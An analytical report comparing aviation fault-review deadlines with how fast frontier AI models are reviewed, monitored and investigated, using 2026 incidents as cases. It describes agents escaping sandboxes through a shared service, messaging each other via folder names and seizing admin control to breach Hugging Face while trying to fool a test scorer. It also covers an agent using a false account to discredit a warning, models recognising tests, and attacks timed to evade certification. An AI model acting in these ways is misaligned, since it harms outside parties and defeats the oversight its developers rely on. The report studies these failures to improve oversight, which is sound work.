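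Many companies also thought 30 days too short for a preliminary analysis, and most thought three months too short for a final one. Airlines and air traffic services had particular trouble with the 72-hour limit. These are opinions, not counts of missed deadlines, and companies have an interest in longer deadlines. They are still worth taking seriously, because aviation analysts work on stable designs and have decades of experience with similar faults, yet many apparently struggle to explain a fault in three months.

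The accident rate in the Commission's data fell from 3.5 per million flights before the reporting regulation to 1.3 after it. The Commission believes the regulation contributed to some extent, but it draws no firm conclusion because other safety measures were in effect in the same years.

### Machine-learning components in aircraft

The A320 case involved conventional software, which engineers write to meet stated requirements. European rules for components that learn from data instead are still in a long cycle of development and review. EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024, and this phase of the work is scheduled to run until 2027, according to Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The agency's first regulatory proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, followed about 20 months after the guidance, in November 2025. It opened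 for three months of comments, with a second proposal planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

EASA's proposal covers human oversight, transparency and safety over a system's whole life, including after approval, according to *Navigating the Runway* from the trade publication Halldale. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, also set out a plan to align aviation with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include continuing risk management and automatic record-keeping, which would help an investigator after an in-service fault.

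Aviation's general safety duties apply to machine learning in the meantime. A trained model installed in an airliner is part of the aircraft's design. If the model malfunctions, staff must report it by the same deadlines as a malfunction in any other system, and EASA can order airlines to remove the model, as it did with the A320 software.

Retraining changes the design, so the same reasoning suggests that a supplier could not retrain an approved model and install the new version without approval. The new proposals may eventually specify which updates count as minor.

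Aviation already has a detailed rule of this kind for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains how it works under the DO-330 standard. A tool stays qualified if its version and conditions of use stay the same. If only the conditions change, the applicant has to show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool changes, it needs requalification, and the applicant first analyses the effects of the change to determine which earlier evidence still holds. The burden of proof is on the applicant throughout. Zietsman argues for a new way of documenting AI systems and treats DO-330 as an analogy, which seems right, since the standard doesn't cover models that help to fly an aircraft.

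Applying that rule to a neural network would be difficult. For the most critical conventional software, engineers must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test, so when they change one function, they can work out what else to check. Retraining a neural network may change most of its weights at once, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. The applicant would have trouble showing that any earlier test result still held, and might have to repeat most of the tests after every update.

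According to Zietsman, ED-324, a European standard for machine learning in aviation, would instead have developers define the conditions in which a model may operate, keep records of the data and earlier models behind it, and set statistical limits on its performance. The target date for the standard is December 2026.

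## Measuring how long review of frontier AI takes

Frontier AI has no single equivalent to the period of about three months that European aviation law gives an airline to explain a reported fault. Before release, the best-known period is the 30 days for which US agencies may examine a model if the company chooses to offer it. After an incident, much depends on who investigates and what they may examine. In the best-documented case of 2026, outside investigators published their account 49 days after the event began, but they spent only six days on site, and their scope excluded related incidents during the models' training.

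### Government access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified process for testing cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

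Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The agencies have no deadline for reaching a conclusion, and the order expressly creates no licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The order provides only for access, so the thirty days are not a review cycle, which would end in a finding that someone can act on.

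The framework also has gaps in scope. It deals with models before release, so it has no step for updates that a company makes later under the same name. Because the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, a model that is dangerous mainly in another way, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, might never qualify.

The length seems to have been a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary. The length greatly affects how many staff the agencies need, because the average number of models under review at once equals the length of a review divided by the gap between releases. The table applies this formula to the gaps measured earlier, 18 days for OpenAI and Anthropic together and 8 days for Segreto's seven companies.

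| Length of review | Models under review at once, two companies | Models under review at once, seven companies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 30 days | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 90 days | 5.0 | 11.3 |

These figures assume that every release gets a full review, so they overstate the reviewers' workload if many smaller models fall below the threshold. They understate it for weeks like the one in July 2026 when several companies released models together. A 90-day review would have been longer than most of OpenAI's intervals between flagships, so the company would often have had its next model ready before the agencies finished reviewing the last one.

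Nobody outside the process can tell how long these reviews take. The agencies met their August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

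While the agencies were writing the framework, OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models. Epoch AI's list shows new models from one or the other on four days between June 2 and August 1, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". This argument has some merit, because the government has put pressure on at least one release. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Epoch dates the model's release to July 9,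 13 days later. That gap roughly indicates how long a government check can delay a model, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons for the timing.

In addition to the order, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS.

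### What outside testers can do in a few days

Companies also let private specialists test some models before release. In late July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of these testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap that prevents large evaluations. The article relies on a handful of testers, so it shows that very short testing periods occur but not how common they are.

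A short testing window matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of long tasks. A tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each run takes eight hours and the cap allows ten at a time, those runs take ten days. A tester with three days would complete 90 runs and have about a 40% chance of missing the behaviour.

Testers also described problems to Axios that extra days would not solve. Larger tests cost more because they use more computing power. Many models now score so highly on routine cyber tests that the results no longer distinguish capable models from very capable ones. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a single such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At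 those prices, the vulnerabilities for a test with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

Models also increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them, according to Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A tester then has to work out how the model would behave if it did not know it was being tested, which takes longer than recording a score. Chan says testers get short windows and limited access because they depend on the companies' goodwill.

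Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should start testing models earlier, because a capable model with the wrong aims could do harm during training or internal tests, before any pre-release review. The Hugging Face break-in, described below, is good evidence for this. It happened during an internal test, and most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Neither a 30-day government review nor a longer window for private testers would have covered that model.

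METR has tried a slower kind of review that covers models inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents (models that work through tasks using software tools) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop. It expected the second finding to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

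From April to mid-August, OpenAI or Anthropic released a new model on eight days, according to Epoch's list. In August, anyone who relied on METR's assessment was applying it to a different set of models, and METR had warned that the answer was likely to change. A review once or twice a year can still be useful for judging a company's security and monitoring, which change more slowly than its models.

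### Legal deadlines after an incident

Three sets of rules set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to a public authority. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it explains how a company can meet its legal duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents. California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. According to CSIS, RAISE sets a single deadline of 72 hours, while the deadlines in S.B. 53 and the EU code vary with the incident's severity.

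The table gives the EU code's deadlines as published in July 2025 and California's as signed in September 2025, so a company that has to comply should check for later amendments.

| Rules | First report | Later reports | Explanation of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | At least every 4 weeks while the incident is unresolved | Due by the final report, within 60 days after the incident is resolved |
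| California's S.B. 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | None |
| EU aviation law | 72 hours to the employer, then 72 hours to the authority | Preliminary results within 30 days | Due within 3 months, in principle |

The American laws set deadlines only for notification. Under S.B. 53, a company has to give the date of the incident, why it qualifies and a short description in plain words, so it could meet the deadline without finding out why its model misbehaved.

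The EU code also calls for an explanation of the incident. The first report covers what happened, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it, and later reports add a root cause analysis and any safeguard failures. The 60 days for the final report start only once the incident is resolved, so a company with a long-running problem could send monthly updates for a year before the final report was due. Even when an incident ends quickly, 60 days is longer than the median of 52.5 days between OpenAI's flagship releases, so the authority may well receive the full explanation after the next flagship is out.

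As in aviation, much depends on when the period starts. The EU code counts from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that notices strange activity but does not connect it to any harm faces no deadline.

Many incidents may also fall outside the American definitions. According to CSIS, all the current state bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Most categories of reportable incident in S.B. 53 require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. People could disagree about whether a break-in that hurts nobody is reportable.

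### Three incidents from the summer of 2026

The next table describes three incidents. The final column gives the number of newly named models the developer released between the event and the last date in the row.

| Incident | Event | Detection by whoever ran the agents | Those affected learn of it | Published explanation | Models released in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19 | By July 16, from Hugging Face's own monitoring; OpenAI's role on July 20 | August 26 | 1 (GPT-5.6) |
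| Agents attack outsiders during a test by the UK AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | July 28 | By July 28, from another programmer | August 4 (events); October (behaviour) | At least 1 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | – | September | – | At least 1 (GPT-5.6) |

Three cases are far too few for an average, and they may not be typical. The table leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also decided most of what the public knows about these cases and when to publish it. The time until publication is only an upper limit on how long an analysis took, because a company may have reached its conclusions weeks earlier and spent the rest of the time on legal review.

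The release counts are low partly because OpenAI released little over the summer. Epoch's list has nothing new from OpenAI between July 10 and August 13, and the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3. If the break-in had started on September 8, a report 49 days later would have come after at least one more release, GPT-6.1 Sol, and October updates to two existing models.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

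Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into part of its systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the public internet. But the sandboxes shared Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages.

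In the table, 11 days pass between the start of the activity and the alert that led OpenAI to act. But OpenAI's technical report describes signs of trouble long before that. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file. More agents found the notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time.

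On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert came on July 5, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory. Staff then found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The staff took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and restarted the cyber tests on July 7.

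The agents had a new message board running by July 8. They could no longer leave notes in files, so they wrote messages in the names of folders. On July 11, they began extracting information from Hugging Face's servers.

Of the eight monitoring tasks, detection worked on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion. Sorting failed because staff saw what the agents were doing but ranked it as tolerable. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, and some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI contained the problem without explaining it. Staff repaired the software that the agents had exploited, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to look to one another for help. The problem returned within about a day of the restart.

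An engineer who replaces a worn aircraft seal without finding out why it wore out runs the same risk, but usually has more time before the new seal fails. When AI agents can try thousands of approaches in a night, the next failure can come sooner after a partial fix.

### Connecting the two investigations

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, states that the company detected and responded to the attack earlier that week. It had closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not whose model they ran on.

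Hugging Face's staff also used a language model to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which they estimate took hours instead of the usual days. They learned what the attacker had done, which was enough to contain the attack, but they couldn't determine why from their own records.

OpenAI held the rest of the evidence about the attack but did not know it. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity linked to ExploitGym. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and this overlap connected the two investigations. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

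Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the first theft of data. If the EU code's five-day deadline applies to a model in internal testing, the five days would have started on July 20, a day before the public announcement. OpenAI could therefore have met the deadline comfortably, even though the June 27 alert was by then more than three weeks old.

Containment took longer than the announcement suggests. On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and cut most of the research environment's links to the internet. It reported shutting down the family of prototype models by July 23, and stopped all training and use of the main prototype on July 25. On July 29, staff found one more saved version from the same family and shut it down. In principle, a developer can withdraw a model it hosts within hours, but only if it knows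 where all the copies are.

One of the two models in the incident was already widely available when OpenAI noticed the activity in its own tests. Most of the activity came from the prototype, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch dates the release of GPT-5.6 to July 9, a day after the activity began and ten days before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI stresses that the agents lacked the public version's safeguards and instructions. That is a real difference, and no evidence suggests that customers' copies did anything similar.

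### From first notice to explanation

Hugging Face and OpenAI explained the incident publicly in stages. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27 and later corrected the stated length of the attack and its description of the affected data. On July 30, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it also corrected its account of which outside parties had been involved. OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement by July 29 and promised more "in the coming weeks" (Fortune, 2026).

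The breach's earlier history became public only on August 5, when OpenAI staff at a security conference in Las Vegas traced its origins to May 7, according to another Fortune article (2026). (OpenAI's technical report starts its account on May 8.) Before the conference, anyone relying on public information would have dated the incident to July and attributed it to a single test.

OpenAI's explanation combines three causes: the test included impossible tasks, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goals. OpenAI reached this explanation by going back through the prototype's training and using automated methods to review millions of records of past runs. No outsider could repeat that analysis without OpenAI's help.

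Outside investigators checked part of it. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents were trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have been a less important goal, because they had found a way to generate the required answers within hours.

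That last finding changes what the correction should be, because better protection of the answer key would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers. The first public accounts could not have established what the agents were after, because the evidence was in the agents' recorded reasoning. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand complete transcripts and enough computing access to search them quickly.

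The investigation was narrow in scope. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), Wijk and colleagues concentrated on July 7 to 13, a period that OpenAI had defined. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned corrections. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they describe. The outside report therefore explains the agents' behaviour well, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI allowed the test to continue on June 27, which an air accident investigator would surely have wanted to know.

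METR has called for independent inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular stages of training and check whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. Aviation investigators similarly publish a preliminary report after a month or more and a probable cause after a year or two.

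The August report came out eight days before GPT-6 Astra. That left little time to apply its findings to the new model, although OpenAI had been sharing evidence with the investigators and could act on their findings before publication. The report was relevant to Astra because on July 19, agents running on another internal model from the same family had used materials left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI notes that this model's later training differed from Astra's, so its behavior is a reason to test Astra for the same fault but doesn't prove that Astra has it.

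### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI, a government tester, had its own incident while running cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. On July 28, its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

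The activity had lasted from July 25 to 28. In a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two tests. It found no evidence of real-world harm. In one case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. According to SC Media, an outside programmer spotted the code and warned the project's maintainer, and the agent then used a false account to try to discredit the warning.

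AISI first disclosed the incident on August 4, seven days after detecting it, and its technical paper was public by the next day. This was much faster than in the Hugging Face case. AISI had only 122 attempts to search, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents. AISI also ran the test itself, so it didn't have to negotiate access to the records.

A short testing window could miss these actions. If each of the 19 came from a different attempt, about 16% of attempts included one. A tester who made only ten attempts, as AISI did on each cyber range in the work described earlier, would then have had an 18% chance of seeing none.

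Explaining the behaviour took until October, when AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic published its own assessment. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. This makes it harder to explain the attack as a misunderstanding about who the target was.

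AISI also ran the scenario on newer Claude models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. If the investigation had stopped at Mythos 5, customers would not have known whether its successors behaved the same way. The whole process took between 9 and 14 weeks from detection, about as long as aviation's three months, and Anthropic released at least Claude Fable 5.1 in that time.

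### The Medicare breach

The longest delay in the table is in notification. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The gap was 9 to 17 weeks, depending on the exact dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in that time. It also released GPT-6 Astra, unless the government learned of the breach in the first two days of September.

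European aviation law would have allowed six days to report the event after someone at the company became aware of it. Even if the AI rules had applied, they might not have helped much. The EU code, S.B. 53 and RAISE all have the company report to a public authority in their own territory, and none sets a deadline for telling the organisation whose systems the model entered. An Australian agency would have had to rely on privacy or data-breach law, or on a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento to pass on the report.

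## Working out which monitoring tasks fit between releases

European airlines have about 90 days to explain a reported fault. Anthropic's releases between November 2025 and July 2026 came a median of 24 days apart. At that pace, an explanation that took 90 days would arrive after three newer models had been released and shortly before a fourth.

For each of the eight monitoring tasks, the review-to-release ratio is the time the task needs divided by the time between releases. It equals the average number of releases during the task. When the ratio is above 1, a successor model normally comes out before the task ends. This can also happen when the ratio is below 1, because faults can appear on any day. For example, if a task takes 6 days and starts on a random day in a 24-day interval, the ratio is 0.25, and there is a one-in-four chance that a new model comes out before the task ends.

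The ratio measures how far a finding will lag behind the newest model, but not how many people the finding still affects, because older models often stay in use.

### How reviews pile up

If every release gets a 90-day review, 3.75 is also the average number of reviews open at once. This calculation, the same one used for the US government's pre-release reviews, is Little's law (open cases = arrival rate × duration). Once the process is running, four reviews are open for 18 days of each 24-day interval and three for the other 6 days, which averages 3.75.

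Using Anthropic's average interval of about 35 days instead of the median gives 2.6 open reviews. The higher figure, based on the median, fits a company that releases steadily every 24 days.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers keep up. Suppose a model arrives every 24 days, and a regulator has two teams that each take 90 days per review. The teams finish about 8 reviews a year while about 15 models arrive, so the queue grows by about 7 a year. A single team could avoid a backlog by reviewing every fourth release, but three out of four models would then have no review of their own. That is reasonable only if findings about one version usually hold for the next three.

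### What a week of use can reveal

Detection can have a much lower ratio than explanation, because a widely used model produces evidence very quickly. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model has no failures in *n* uses, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A bound of 1% requires about 300 uses without a failure. A bound of 1 in 10 million requires about 30 million, which is far more than any tester is likely to run but may be less than a day's traffic for a popular chatbot.

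People notice only some share *d* of failures, however, so the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). If they notice 5%, supporting the same claim takes 20 times as many uses.

In a hypothetical example, people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and it fails dangerously in 1 of every 10 million, or 10 times a day. If someone notices 5% of these failures, the company learns of an average of 0.5 a day, or 3 over six days. The chance that it learns of at least one in six days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. If releases are 24 days apart, the ratio of those six days to the time between releases is 0.25.

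By then about 60 failures have happened, most of them unnoticed. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million is negligible for one person, since someone who had ten conversations a day would wait about 2,700 years on average to encounter a failure. Software engineers have long known about faults this rare. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that surfaced roughly once in 5,000 years of use. With 100 million conversations a day, a fault like that can appear within hours.

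The share of failures that people notice matters as much as the amount of traffic. In the next table, that share changes and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Share noticed | Noticed per day | Days for a 95% chance of noticing one | Ratio to a 24-day interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 30 | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 300 | 12.5 |

A wrong dose that a pharmacist would question might belong near the top of the table. Subtly bad advice that the user follows and never connects to harm probably belongs near the bottom. Detecting that kind of failure takes longer than the release interval, even for a very popular model.

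Small customers can't rely on this method. A clinic with 50,000 conversations a day and the same 5% noticing rate would need about 33 years to have a 95% chance of noticing the failure. Only the developer, or someone who pools reports from many customers, sees enough use to find the failure between releases.

### Why the cause takes longer than the detection

One noticed failure is enough to show that something is wrong. Finding the cause means working out what would have prevented the failure, and having more users doesn't speed that up much.

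AISI noticed its July 2026 incident within three days. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported a week later that the researchers still weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI published its analysis of the agent's behaviour on October 23, 87 days after detection, which is 3.6 times as long as a 24-day release interval.

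Anthropic tried to explain some of its own incidents much faster and had to revise the explanation. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cyber tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away considerable evidence that the targets were real. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

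The fuller investigation relied on experiments that take time to design. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Investigators reran the model from the moment it found the company, varying the evidence it saw. When they left the evidence unchanged, the model acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record that showed a long-established business only lowered this to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and a direct note from the operator lowered it to zero.

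These results suggest that Opus 4.7 would have stopped if it had known it lacked permission, and that proof the target was real was not enough to make it stop. Many more incident reports might not have distinguished between these two explanations. Anthropic still found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in its worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5.

Detection can also be slow. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which staff found only in August while assembling records for METR. In the meantime, Anthropic had released new models on seven days, according to Epoch AI's list. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the failure, so the arithmetic about millions of users did not apply.

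### When the sums fail

The 3/*n* rule depends on conditions that Zhao describes for software reliability in general, and each of them can fail for frontier models. The uses must be independent and resemble future use, the version must stay fixed, and someone must judge accurately whether each result was a failure.

Clustered failures reduce the number of independent trials. Suppose a model handles 30 million conversations without a noticed failure, but all of them come through the software of 300 business customers. If the fault depends on how a customer has set up the model, those conversations amount to only 300 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of customers with the faulty setup is then 1%, and a single new customer with that setup could produce thousands of failures in a day. Agents that communicate create a similar problem. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging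 Face after sharing a message board, so counting them as 700 separate decisions would be a mistake.

A model's error rate can change after release, even if the model doesn't, because people start using it differently. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten users ask questions like those in the easier set, the model is wrong about 13% of the time. If the mix reverses, it is wrong about 41% of the time. A company that opens a model to a new group of users, or connects it to a new tool, should therefore restart the count for that use.

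**Harms too severe to wait for.** The six-day wait in the hypothetical may be acceptable if each failure is a rude reply, but not if each one could kill somebody. A long record without failures may also be impossible to collect in advance. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability for an AI system and then test by sampling whether the system meets it. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

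By the 3/*n* rule, showing through failure-free operation alone that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. Levy and Perl suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula. If the margin of error has to be as small as the one-in-a-billion threshold, the standard version requires about 2.3 quintillion samples. Their approach looks more practical for common, moderate failures than for catastrophic ones, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

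An adaptive attacker can wait until testing is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves how much harm this can allow. In the proof, an evaluator tests a system, certifies it and stops looking. An attacker who can tamper with the system, for instance by altering the information it receives, does nothing until the system is certified. Before certification, the evaluator sees exactly what an untampered system would produce, so no statistical test can distinguish the two.

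Suppose certification permits *H* further tasks that nobody inspects. The expected number of extra failures is at least

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − *γ*)

where *v* is the failure rate under attack, *p* is the ordinary failure rate, and 1 − *γ* is the minimum chance that the evaluator certifies an untampered system. With 1,000 tasks, an attack that works half the time, no ordinary failures and a 95% chance of certification, that is 475 failures. The length of the test doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer review before release would not help unless it also made certification less likely.

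The proof assumes that the certificate is irrevocable and that the attacker can see it, behaves perfectly before it is issued and keeps access afterwards. These are strong assumptions, but Singh's experiments suggest that an attacker doesn't need to see the certificate directly. A language model directing the attacks received only unreliable hints about whether testing was still going on. Its average estimate of the chance that certification had already happened was 7% during testing and 74% afterwards.

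Singh also tested continued monitoring with a monitor that could shut the system down. Over 24 simulated banking tasks, security violations fell from an average of 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. The monitor also cut the average number of tasks carried out to 12.21, so most of the reduction came from stopping work. The result is still useful because a monitor is meant to stop a system that is under attack.

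A developer can keep monitoring a hosted model and can withdraw it, so two of the proof's assumptions don't hold. Publishing downloadable weights is much closer to Singh's worst case, because it amounts to issuing a certificate that nobody can revoke.

### When a finding still holds for the next version

An explanation that takes 90 days comes too late to protect a faulty model's early users, but it may still protect users of newer models with the same fault.

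Safety engineers have a partial method for deciding which old evidence to keep. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) proposes giving each piece of evidence a version number and a list of the inputs behind it, with their versions. When an input changes, a program can search for all the evidence that depended on the old version. This should work well for an AI update that changes only a filter or a system prompt. But new weights affect almost every test result, so the search would flag nearly all the evidence.

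Whether to repeat a check depends partly on how much work it takes. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) separates evidence that takes a lot of resources to renew, such as results from a physical testing site, from evidence that engineers can easily produce from scratch. Many AI tests are easy to rerun, and rerunning them is usually better than arguing about whether the old results still apply.

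Engineers who can't repeat a test have to estimate the effect of a change. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that data from an old system is often a poor guide to a new one, because the design, use and environment have all changed. It recommends using expert judgement to estimate the change in reliability. AI investigators can often measure the change instead, by replaying an incident on the successor model. They give the new model the record up to the moment before the harm and see what it does next.

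Anthropic replayed three of its incidents. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to an attack, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Claude Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back from the attack in replays of a record from an internal research model. Later in that record, the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, the research model stopped again about 5.5% of the time, and Opus 5 never stopped. Replaying only the Mythos 5 incident would have given an investigator much too favourable a view of Opus 5.

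Most of these replays covered a single step, and the new model had to continue from another model's actions, in a position it might never have reached by itself. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated version of the scenario and let each model start from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse.

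Replays also tend to make the new model look better than it is. Investigators choose an incident because the old model failed in it, so a new model with just as many faults elsewhere would still look like an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes a similar bias in its own tests, where lower scores for earlier models were to be expected because the prompts were designed to get past those models' safeguards. OpenAI partly dealt with this by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

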